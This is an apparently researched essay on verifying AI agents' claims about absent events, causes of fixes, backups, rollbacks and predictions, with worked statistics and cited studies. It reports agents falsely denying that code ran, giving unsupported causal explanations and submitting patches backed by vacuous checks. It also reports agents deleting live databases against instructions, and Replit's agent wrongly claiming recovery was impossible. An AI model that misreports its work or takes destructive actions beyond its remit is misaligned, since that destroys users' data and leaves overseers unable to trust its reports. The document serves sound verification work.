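An agent that can tell when a search is complete also knows when to stop. In a test with 22 file tasks, nine of which were impossible, the agent executed 55 steps with local closed-world knowledge and 724 without it, because it kept searching for things that weren't there. It also ran out of time on eight tasks without that knowledge. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) developed the method further, and *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) later presented a more general one.

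Agents built on language models usually don't keep such a list of what they know completely, so a checker has to work it out from the log. The idea also explains why "I changed only export.py and its test" is easier to verify than "Nothing else calls the old function". A comparison of complete snapshots covers every file in them, so any file that isn't in the diff didn't change. A text search isn't guaranteed to find every call.

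### How much an empty search proves

An imperfect search can still be good evidence. Let p be the probability, before the search, that another call exists. Let s be the search's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a call if there is one. If the search never reports a call that doesn't exist, the probability that one exists after an empty search is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar projects contain another call, so p = 0.2. A search with s = 0.9 finds the call in 180 of them and misses it in the other 20. It also finds nothing in the 800 projects without a call, so 20 of its 820 empty results are wrong, or about 2%. With s = 0.5, the search misses the call in 100 projects, and 100 of its 900 empty results are wrong, or about 11%.

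| Probability before the search | After an empty search with s = 0.5 | With s = 0.9 | With s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

If the search couldn't have found the call, s is 0 and the probability stays at p. An agent that searched only `billing`, for example, couldn't have found a call in `scripts`.

Repeating a search helps only if the new search can find what the old one missed. Two independent searches with s = 0.5 would reduce the probability from 20% to about 6%. Running the same `grep` command twice on the same files would reduce it only to 11%, the same as running it once. Combining a text search with a call graph would give a result somewhere in between, because the two methods miss some of the same calls.

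The sensitivity is usually unknown, but a checker can estimate it by measuring what fraction of known calls the search finds. The estimate will tend to be too high if people found the known calls with a similar search, since the list will lack the calls that are hard to find. Sensitivity can be quite low. The call-graph tools that Samhi and colleagues tested on Android apps missed an average of 61% of the functions that ran. If a tool has a 39% chance of detecting that a function is in use, and p is 0.2, there is still a 13% chance that the function is in use when the tool finds nothing.

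Veterinary scientists use the same reasoning to show that a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that they usually assume there are no false positives because, when a disease is absent or rare, someone investigates every positive test until it is confirmed or ruled out. A checker can do the same for code by reading each line that a search finds, since a comment that mentions `round_line` isn't a call.

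Their results also apply only to the places they sampled. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* studied a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. It used Bayes' theorem, from which the formula above follows, to estimate the probability that the disease was absent, and excluded areas that nobody had sampled. For code, this means calculating the probability only for the folders the agent searched.

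### Checking that a call was never made

An agent may report that something did not happen, for example "I sent nothing outside the company". SAURON, a verifier built by Sanayei and colleagues, confirms that an agent called a tool by checking the log entries that the investigating model cites. To confirm that the agent never called the tool, SAURON goes through every tool call in the record.

SAURON doesn't count an empty search by its investigating model as evidence of absence, because the model sees the log through queries that shorten long entries and, by default, return at most 20 matches. This rule avoids the mistake of an agent that searches part of a project and reports on all of it.

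Even a complete check for calls to one tool shows only whether the agent called that tool. An agent that never called `send_email` may have sent a message from a script it ran through the shell. Sanayei and colleagues therefore require the verifier to read the relevant parts of the log before it accepts a broader claim about behavior. A requirement that no item in a set has some property needs evidence that covers the whole set. When SAURON judges eight or more requirements together, a separate model call checks whether the evidence does so.

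In one group of tests, the researchers added a claim to the agents' final responses that they had sent nothing outside, and inserted a contradicting message into half of the logs. SAURON's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was at least 0.90 both there and on tests in which the researchers had deleted a successful call from the log and the correct verdict was that the call hadn't happened. But the agents had made those calls in the original runs, so the high score also shows that a missing entry can mislead a checker who has only the log.

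A missing call isn't always a fault. One requirement was to recheck the February data if the user asked whether the total was complete, but the user never asked. SAURON found no recheck and marked the requirement as unmet, but the human reviewers considered it met.

Basu proposes signed tool receipts, which allow a simpler check. If an agent says it found nothing, the verifier accepts the claim only if the receipt shows zero results. Basu tested this on 200 false absence claims, each created by changing the agent's response to "no results found" when the tool had returned results. The check caught 91.3% of them, which isn't a whole number of claims, so the figure may be an average over several runs.

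The test therefore measures how well receipts reveal that an agent has misreported its search, not whether the search was adequate. If an agent looks for emails from "Alise" instead of "Alice", the tool returns zero results, and the verifier accepts "There are no emails from Alice". The receipt contains only a hash of the query, so a checker has to read the query in the tool-call log to find the misspelling.

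### Claims that nothing happened

To verify a claim like "No export failed last night", the checker has to establish that the log would contain any failure from that night. Routine entries can help show this. If the export program normally logs something every few minutes, but the log has no entries between one and six in the morning, the lack of logged failures in those hours is no evidence that the exports worked. If the entries are numbered consecutively, the checker can detect that someone deleted one from the middle of the log, but not that the program never logged an event.

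It is often better to verify the corresponding positive claim. If 340 invoices were due for export and the log lists 340 different successful exports, the checker doesn't need to rely on the absence of error messages.

Agents also falsely claim that something did not happen during their own work. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, compared agents' final reports with independent logs in 62 trials in which untrusted code had run. Only 13 reports mentioned the security issue, and three of those denied that the code had run. The logs for those three trials recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

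Three reports are too few to estimate how often agents make such denials, and an agent may sincerely deny that a file ran because it didn't notice. A checker who has only the tool-call log could make the same mistake, because a logged command may run code that the log doesn't list. Without an independent record that covers all such code, the checker should mark the claim "That file never ran" as undecidable.

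## Claims that a change caused a result

When an invoice agent writes "The rounding change fixed the export", the log can show that it edited export.py and that a later export had the right total. But the agent is also claiming that the total would still be wrong without the edit, and the log can't show that because that run never took place. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) define a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. They argue that proving causation requires removing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect disappears.

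### Removing the change and putting it back

Suppose an invoice has lines of 3.346, 3.336 and 3.338. The old code rounds each line before adding them and gets 10.03. The new code adds first and gets the right total, 10.02. The agent also doubled a timeout, cleared a cache and restarted the server, so the checker has to separate the rounding change from the rest:

1. Run the export with the old code and confirm that the total is 10.03. If it is already 10.02, the restart, the cleared cache or changed data may have fixed the export.
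2. Apply only the rounding change and run the export again. If the total is still wrong, the change isn't enough by itself.
3. Remove the change and run the export once more. If the total stays right, something that happened alongside the change fixed it.

The checker should use the same saved invoices for every run, and clear the cache and restart the server before each one. The timeout keeps its old value throughout. None of these can then explain a difference between the runs. If every run starts from a fresh copy of the whole system, steps 1 and 3 are the same experiment, so the removal step is most useful on a system that nobody can reset.

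Some other explanations remain possible after all three steps. The fault the checker reproduced may not be the one customers reported. The edit may also hide the fault without repairing it, for instance by always returning 10.02.

An edit can also stop a symptom without fixing its cause. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a messaging system that kept crashing because it loaded an entire audience into memory at once. The team doubled the memory limit and the crashes stopped, but the program still loaded everything at once. The team could fairly claim that the higher limit stopped the crashes, but not that it fixed their cause.

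### Two explanations that nobody had isolated

The database "fix" from the SWE-chat study fails at step 2. Its routine discarded every SQL statement that was supposed to create the missing tables. Running the program once with the edit in place would have shown that the claim was false before the agent made it.

In another case from Yang and colleagues, a desktop application played no sound. Its code passed the audio through steps that adjusted the volume and then a component called a media-stream destination, which fed an audio player. A subagent suggested that this component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, the main agent stated as fact that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data".

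The agent then wrote a replacement that built successfully, which shows only that the code compiles. Bypassing the whole processing chain later worked, but this didn't identify the component as the cause, since the fault could have been anywhere in the chain. A checker could keep the volume steps and replace only the destination, or measure the signal just before and after it.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims, of which 25 (7.4%) were unsupported causal explanations like this one. That share understates how often causal reasoning went wrong, because they put the database case in a different category, for agents that treat an intermediate step as proof of a working result. It is also a share of admitted errors, so it is not the error rate for causal claims.

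Evidence can disprove an explanation without revealing the real cause. In a third case, an agent said a completion message was missing because a tool called Fractor doesn't print it in trial mode. The user produced a trial run in which Fractor had printed the message. This disproved the explanation but didn't show why the message was missing.

### Fail-to-pass tests

SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software issues from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, includes a before-and-after comparison in its grading. *StatePortal* (2026) defines a fail-to-pass test as one that fails on the code before the developers' repair and passes after it, and a pass-to-pass test as one that passes on both versions. Pass-to-pass tests help catch patches that fix one thing but break another. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the grading service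 applies the agent's patch and the developers' tests to the old version of the project, and counts the issue as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes.

Because the environment is fixed, a restart or changed data can't explain why a test now passes. But the result applies to the whole patch, so if the patch contains both the rounding change and the longer timeout, a fail-to-pass test doesn't show which of them mattered.

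The checker also has to find out why the test failed before the repair. *SWE-Factory* (2025) gives an example in which the test program crashed on the old code before running any tests, because it couldn't import something that the repair adds. After the repair, all 21 tests ran and passed. Someone who compared only the exit codes would conclude that the repair had removed a fault, although no test had detected one.

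Fail-to-pass tests let some wrong patches through. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used extra tests and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. Some real repairs have no fail-to-pass test. The project's tests then pass with or without the repair, so they can't support a claim that it fixed anything.

Agents' own checks often have this weakness. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit in 643 attempts at 110 repair tasks. They reran each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' repaired version. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed on the agent's code and gave usable results on both other versions.

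| On the faulty code | On the developers' repair | What the agent's passing check shows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch changed the faulty behavior | 1,007 |
| Fails | Fails | The patch changed something, but the check depends on details of the patch | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | The patch didn't break this behavior | 1,141 |
| Passes | Fails | The check contradicts the developers' repair | 30 |

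46% of the passing checks would also have passed without the patch. For example, an agent fixing how dates appear in different languages might test only that the output is text, which was already true before the fix. Such checks can still catch new faults. More concerning, in 23.8% of the attempts where the agent received no feedback, it submitted a patch with no positive evidence other than such checks.

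Xu and Wu then told the agent, after each passing check, whether the check also passed on the faulty code. With this feedback, 13.6% of attempts ended without better evidence, compared with 21.4% when the agent instead got a general reminder to consider what its check covered. The agent repaired nearly the same share of bugs in both cases (66.8% and 66.0%). In a smaller test with GPT-5.6 Terra, the specific feedback had no detectable benefit beyond the reminder.

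### When several edits could be responsible

Removing one edit at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent made the rounding change and also made the export copy its total from the accounts database, where the total is right. Either edit alone corrects the total. If the checker removes just one of them, the total stays right, which suggests that the removed edit didn't matter. But the fault returns when the checker removes both.

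Two edits may also fix a fault only when they are made together. For example, the nightly export job might use an old copy of export.py until a second edit makes it load the copy with the rounding change. Removing either edit then brings the fault back. The rounding change was necessary, but a colleague who copies only that change into another version of the software won't fix the export there.

| Edits in place | Total if either edit is enough | Total if the export needs both |
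|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rounding change only | Right | Wrong |
| Second edit only | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Right | Right |

Before checking a claim that an edit fixed a failing export, the checker should decide whether "fixed" means that the edit was enough to make the export work or that the export would still fail without it. If either of two edits would have been enough on its own, the claim is true in the first sense and false in the second.

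Testing every combination of 20 edits would take more than a million runs. If the changes are in order, such as a series of commits, the checker can use bisection instead. The checker tests the version in the middle, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats. About ten tests are enough for 1,000 commits, as long as the result changes only once in the series. The `git bisect` command automates this search.

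Delta debugging handles changes that have no order. Cleve and Zeller describe it as a way to find the changes that broke a program, but it can also find the ones that repaired it. Suppose the agent made the rounding change, a longer timeout, the edit that loads the new file and a new test, and that the export needs the rounding and loading edits together:

1. The program tries the edits in two halves. The rounding change with the timeout gives the wrong total, and so does the loading edit with the test.
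2. It then tries each edit alone, and each set of three. The set without the timeout gives the right total, so it discards the timeout.
3. It repeats this with the remaining three edits, and finds that the total is also right without the test.
4. Neither of the last two edits works alone, so it stops and returns both.

The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single edit brings the fault back. A smaller set might still exist, but finding it would require removing several edits at once. When either of two edits is enough, the method returns only the one it tries first.

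For n changes, the search takes about log₂ n tests in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst. Cleve and Zeller applied it to a new version of the debugger GDB that differed from the old version in 8,721 places. Most combinations of these changes didn't produce a working program. The search still found the one responsible change after 470 tests, or 97 when they grouped the changes by function.

### Faults that come and go

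Clean runs are weaker evidence when the fault was intermittent. If it appears in a share f of runs and the edit did nothing, the probability of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 30% of runs, the probability of five clean runs after an edit that has no effect is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The probability is about 6% for eight clean runs and 4% for nine.

| Share of runs with the fault | Clean runs needed for less than 5% | For less than 1% |
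|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

These percentages are not the probability that the edit was useless. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, makes this common mistake when it treats 44 clean runs as showing a 99% probability of a real improvement. Suppose that only ten of 100 attempted fixes work, and that a working fix removes the fault completely. All ten would produce five clean runs, but so would about 15 of the 90 useless ones, so most of the fixes that pass this test would be useless. If the test required nine clean runs, more than a quarter of the fixes that pass would still be useless.

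The original failure rate is usually an estimate. *MCPA* (2019) recommends calculating with the lower end of its confidence interval. If the fault appeared in three of ten runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 6.7%, and the checker needs 44 clean runs instead of nine before the probability of seeing them without a fix falls below 5%. Even a long clean series may show only that the failure rate fell somewhat. To show at the 1% level that an edit reduced a 30% failure rate to below 3%, the checker needs about 150 clean runs.

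The runs must also be comparable. If the fault appears only when many customers use the system, clean runs at night are no evidence of a fix. Alternating between the old and new code under the same load guards against this. The removal step is easier to interpret, since one failure with the old code is enough to show the fault has returned.

Intermittent faults also disrupt the search for the responsible change, because a bisection can continue in the wrong half if a faulty version happens to pass its test once. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that classical delta debugging, too, assumes a test always gives the same result. The checker therefore has to repeat every test or use a version of the method designed for flaky tests.

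Making the fault more frequent often saves more time than running more tests. The textbook suggests adding delays at suspicious points, increasing the load, or counting near misses. In one of its examples, a fault appeared about once in 100 hours, so each bisection step would have taken almost 500 hours. A related near miss occurred about once an hour, and the developers found the cause in less than a week by counting those instead.

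### How well agents diagnose faults

Pinto's study examined Claude Code's work on eight database incidents at a large company. In all five incidents that depended on several processes running at once, the agent's first diagnosis was wrong. While investigating slow message delivery, it proposed and rejected six explanations. For example, it identified the scheduler as the cause, but changing the scheduler's setting made no difference. Delivery was slow because the system retried at most five groups of messages at a time, and raising that limit to eight fixed the problem.

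Pinto concludes that the agent's main limitation was its lack of access to the live system, although four of the five incidents also involved reasoning errors. The sample is small, Pinto directed the agent and classified the incidents alone, and an open DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the model calls. But the access problem is general, because a company will rarely reintroduce a fault that affects customers just to confirm its cause, and the fault may never appear in a test copy without the live load.

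In a simulation, researchers can restore the exact earlier state and run the experiment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, gave 13 models the records of 62 failed agent runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model had to pick one step and replace the agent's action there. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the new action and five times with its own:

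causal repair = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action).

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons.

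In one run, most models identified an email to a customer as the mistake. Replacement emails from seven of the models each led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead identified a refund one step earlier, but its correction led to no successes, compared with three for the original refund. A high score doesn't prove that a model found the original mistake, because a later action can sometimes make the run succeed despite that mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces single steps and reruns the rest to find which steps were responsible.

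In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning text of four open models and traced 127 of 188 failed patches to false statements about the code or the task. Shortly before an agent submitted its patch, they corrected one such statement and asked the agent to revise its work. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%), but only 21 corrections (11.5%) resolved the whole task, often because other defects remained.

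The 89.0% shows that the corrections helped, but it is weaker evidence that the false statements caused the defects, because telling an agent the relevant fact could help it fix a defect with another cause. Only asking the agent to recheck its patch, as a comparison, would have shown how much of the effect came from the correction. The study also gives a rough idea of how reliable agents' predictions about their own fixes are. An automated assessor judged 14.7% of statements about what a proposed fix would achieve to be false, compared with 5.5% of statements about what the task required.

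An agent can also name the right cause without having established it. *Beyond Fault Localization*, a 2026 study of agents that diagnose failures in online services, found that agents could identify the faulty service but be wrong about how the fault had spread. *DataTrace* (2026) therefore grades both an agent's answer and the evidence it inspected, and marks a correct answer as a lucky guess if the agent didn't inspect the evidence for it.

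## Claims about backups, rollback and recovery

The invoice agent also reported, "A backup exists and the migration can be rolled back." A checker can look for the backup, but the second claim is about what would happen if somebody tried to undo the migration. The checker can test it by trying the rollback on a copy of the system, and anything less gives only indirect evidence. Checking the claim that the rounding change fixed the export, by contrast, requires reconstructing what happened in the past.

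### From a backup command to a working restore

A log might contain the command `pg_dump invoices > before.sql`, which copies a PostgreSQL database into a file. The evidence that this copy would help in an emergency can range from very weak to fairly strong.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A backup command ran | The agent tried to make a copy | Whether the command produced one |
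| A file exists | Something created a file | Whether it is empty, incomplete or a copy of the wrong database |
| Its checksum matches | The file is the same as when somebody computed the checksum | Whether it was complete at that time |
| It restores to a separate system | The database program can read it | Whether all the data are there and the application can use them |
| The restored application works | People could do the tasks that the checker tried | How much recent work is missing, and how long a real recovery would take |
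| Recovery meets the limits on lost data and time | This backup was good enough under the conditions of the test | Whether a real failure would also destroy the backup |

The first three kinds of evidence are easy to collect but weak. The shell creates `before.sql` before `pg_dump` starts, so the file exists even if the program fails at once. A checksum is a hash of the file's contents, so if the disk filled up halfway through the backup, a checksum computed afterward would still match the incomplete file.

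The checker should restore to a separate system because a faulty backup could otherwise overwrite good data. That system also needs to be cut off from the original, because if the restored application's settings still point to the live database, the application will pass every test without using the backup.

For the last row, companies usually set two limits: a recovery point objective (RPO) for lost data and a recovery time objective (RTO) for the outage. The quantities to compare with them are

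data lost = time of the failure − time of the last usable backup,

downtime = time the service returns − time of the failure.

A company that backs up its invoices every night can lose almost 24 hours of them, or more if the latest backup is unusable.

### How GitLab's backups failed

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how several safeguards failed together. GitLab hosts software projects. An engineer who was repairing the standby copy of its database deleted the files on the main server by mistake. He or she stopped within a second or two, but about 300 GB had gone. GitLab had four ways to recover the data:

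- **Daily backups:** the storage folder for them was empty. The backup job used version 9.2 of `pg_dump` with a version 9.6 database, so it stopped with an error. The job sent failure notices by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked a required signature.
- **The standby database:** engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.
- **The cloud provider's disk snapshots:** GitLab had not turned these on for its database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were sufficient.
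- **Snapshots for the test system:** these worked, and an engineer happened to have made one about six hours earlier.

Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system had slow disks. Its database also lacked all webhooks (settings that notify other programs of changes) because the copying procedure had removed them. GitLab had to recover them from a second copy. A checker who only confirmed that the database loaded would not have noticed that the webhooks were missing.

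GitLab permanently lost a little over six hours of changes, which affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The backup job had run on schedule, so a log of its starts would have supported the claim "The backup ran" but would not have shown that the data could be recovered. GitLab says nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

GitLab's current recovery policy requires much stronger evidence. Every day, a program restores the database to a new system and queries it. Every hour, another program restores a randomly chosen disk of code projects and checks for recent commits, which would reveal a copy that is readable but out of date. Staff also rehearse disaster recovery every quarter and measure the results against the two limits.

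### Backups that disappear with the data

A backup protects data from deletion only if no single command, account or disk failure can destroy both the data and the backup. In two incidents in early 2026, an agent's command deleted a database along with the backups its owner relied on.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, describes the first in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers according to a list called the state file. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicate servers. It had unpacked an archive from Grigorev's old computer and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live platform. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the platform's database and all its automatic snapshots.

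Amazon's event log recorded a backup from 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. Amazon's support staff then found a snapshot that wasn't visible from his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Someone who checked only the event log would have confirmed that a backup was made, although Grigorev couldn't have used it without Amazon's help.

Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table. This tests the restore, but a row count alone doesn't show that the application would work.

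The second incident involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent in the code editor Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The hosting company, Railway, stored backups on the same volume (a virtual disk) as the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays founder Jeremy Crane's account that a single request deleted the data and all the backups on that volume, causing a 30-hour outage. The Daily WTF quotes Crane, who pointed to a line in Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

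Railway's account differs somewhat. In the company's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request deleted the volume immediately and that Railway's interface offered no way to undo this. But he writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site for disasters. The company recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on April 27 in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any such deletion.

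In a third case, a developer reported in July 2026 that a Claude Opus 5 agent had emptied the live database of a personal project while repairing its structure. The AI Incident Database traces this to `prisma migrate diff`, a command for planning a migration. According to Prisma, the tool's maker, such planning can use a "shadow database", which the tool wipes at the start of every run without asking. If someone enters the live database's address as the shadow database's address, planning a migration erases the real data. Backups recovered only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The case rests mainly on the developer's account.

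People sometimes blame AI agents for deletions the agents didn't cause. In October 2026 a newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish reality series. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster denied this. The broadcaster said its investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and it also blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the launch slipped to 2027.

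### Replit's agent said that recovery was impossible

An agent can also wrongly deny that data are recoverable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding service Replit when its agent deleted his live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his posts about it. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

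The public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and from statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, which The Stack and Fortune quote.

| Question | What Lemkin reported | What Masad confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent delete? | The live database, despite his instruction to change nothing | Data from the live database, which he called "unacceptable" |
| What did it say about recovery? | That a rollback was impossible and it had destroyed every version | The quoted statements don't address this |
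| Could anyone recover the data? | Yes, the rollback worked | Replit has backups, and one click restores a whole project |

Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack notes, so outsiders can't tell why the agent gave the wrong answer, or whether it had tried a rollback or looked for backups. Replit's documentation at the time described a rollback feature that covered database changes, so Lemkin could have found evidence against the agent's statement without any logs.

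An agent that says "the data can't be recovered" is claiming that no recoverable copy exists. One successful restore would disprove this, but supporting it would require ruling out every copy and every person who might hold one. Grigorev's and PocketOS's data both seemed lost to their owners, but each hosting company had a way to recover it. The agent should report which recovery methods it tried and who else might have a copy. A false claim can also become true if the user believes it and stops looking, because many services delete old backups after a set time.

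Replit's users now restore the development and live databases separately. According to Replit's documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but does not change the live database. The live database has its own history, seven days long by default, and the owner can restore it to any second in that period. According to the same documentation, a user who has restored it can then go further back but not forward again. Even a successful restore can therefore lose data if the user picks the wrong time.

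### Why reversing the code isn't enough

Suppose the invoice migration also rounded every stored amount to whole cents. Putting the old version of export.py back doesn't change the stored amounts. An undo script can't recover them either, because 3.346 and 3.352 both became 3.35 and nothing in the new value shows which one it was. *Revisable by Design* (2026) expresses the requirement as an equation. An action a is reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that

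exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Rounding has no such inverse unless somebody saved the original amounts.

The word "rollback" adds to the confusion because the database command `ROLLBACK` cancels only changes that the program hasn't yet made permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a common database tool for agents and found that it made each update permanent before returning, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to cancel.

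Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent can already write it back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The rounded amounts fail the first condition, and Grigorev's database failed the second. An email to a customer fails the third, since the agent can send a correction but can't make the customer forget the first message. A password that the agent published by mistake also fails the third, since deleting the page doesn't remove the copies that readers made. The company can make the old password useless by replacing it, but that doesn't return any data that somebody has already taken with it.

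From these conditions they derive five classes of action. The examples here apply them to an office like the invoice agent's.

| Class | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading export.py |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Placing an order that the shop will cancel for a fixed fee |
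| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the accounts |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending a customer's invoice to a stranger |

Such labels are judgments. Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, assigned classes to 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, he chose the same class for only 75 and a higher one for 67. A tool's label is therefore weak evidence for an agent's claim that an action "can be rolled back".

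### An undo that destroys later work

Even an exact restore can erase work that other people have done since the copy was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, then added a colleague's edit to it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

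They found the same problem in a database. The agent had created a table, and someone else had then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted that row, but the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A checker who compared only the state before the run with the state after the undo would have recorded a perfect recovery.

Standard undo commands also left traces or lost information. Undoing a Git commit in the documented way restored the files, but if the commit had completed a merge, it did not restore Git's markers of the unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

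Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims and ran each on two to four small artificial examples, so the results don't show how often an undo fails in practice. But they suggest a better test for the invoice agent's claim. The checker restores the backup to a separate system, applies the migration, and adds a new invoice. It then runs the rollback and confirms that the old amounts are back and the new invoice is still there.

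### Recovery plans and rewind tools

Some recent systems plan how to undo an action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) derives recovery steps for an action so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. It contrasts this with two earlier systems. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverts them. A written recovery plan gives a checker specific steps to test, but it isn't evidence that the steps work until somebody has run them.

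Other tools let an agent abandon a bad approach and return to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and carries over information from the failed attempt. It also describes lower-level tools such as CRIU, which saves a running program so it can resume later, and DeltaBox, which restores both the files and the running programs in an agent's sandbox. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can call a rollback tool, but it supplies only a reason, and the request can't change the environment. The agent returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

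These tools can't reverse anything that has left the sandbox. If an agent emails a customer and then rewinds, its restored context may not include the email, and it may send another. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects so that it can restrict what an agent repeats after a rewind. The harness should also keep the log entries from abandoned attempts, because otherwise a checker would have no record of the first email.

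### Restore drills in a training sandbox

A company may hesitate to delete a live database to test a backup, but in a sandbox this costs little. Developers can save the whole sandbox when the agent delivers its report and run a drill:

1. The harness deletes the database and everything on the same disk.
2. It gives a clean system only the backup and the agent's recovery instructions.
3. It follows the instructions, compares the restored data with its own record, and tests the application.
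4. It measures the lost data and the elapsed time.

The harness can then return to the saved sandbox and test the rollback of the migration separately, with some later invoices added.

The harness's own snapshot should not count as the agent's backup, because it can reverse everything inside the sandbox. If it counted, "the migration can be rolled back" would be true in every run, even if the agent had saved nothing. A company that later used the agent might have no such snapshot. The drill should also destroy whatever a real accident would destroy. If it deletes only the database, a backup on the same disk will pass, even though a single request to delete the disk, like the one at PocketOS, would destroy both.

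Designers can use the same method to test whether an agent falsely denies that data can be recovered. They could hide a working backup from the agent's usual view, delete the data, and ask the agent whether recovery is possible. Because they know the backup works, they would know that the claim "The data are gone for good" is false.

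## Claims about future consequences

The invoice agent also reported, "Exports will stay under two seconds next month." A checker can test a backup today by deleting a copy of the database, but nobody can run next month's exports yet. No log, diff or environment state contains their timings, so the claim is undecidable when the agent delivers its report. The checker can still make sure that somebody can check it later.

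### Wording a prediction so that someone can check it

A checkable version of the agent's claim might read:

> From January 1 to January 31, 99% of invoice exports with up to 5,000 lines will finish within two seconds of the customer's click, as long as customers start no more than 200 exports an hour. The web server's log will show the times.

This version includes the measured quantity, the threshold, the conditions, the dates and the source of the result. But if the source is a server log that records an export only when it finishes, the log omits every export that hangs, and the claim could look true in a month when many customers never got their file.

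A conditional prediction can also go untested because its conditions weren't met. If customers start 400 exports an hour and each takes five seconds, the prediction hasn't failed, because it didn't cover that load. The claim that a migration can be rolled back is also conditional. For any claim, the agent has to state the conditions before anyone sees the result.

The claim "This will scale" includes no load, time limit or date. If exports slow down at ten times today's load, a reader can't tell whether the claim covered that load. Because no result could contradict the claim, a month of good performance is hardly evidence for it.

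### What a finite record can refute or confirm

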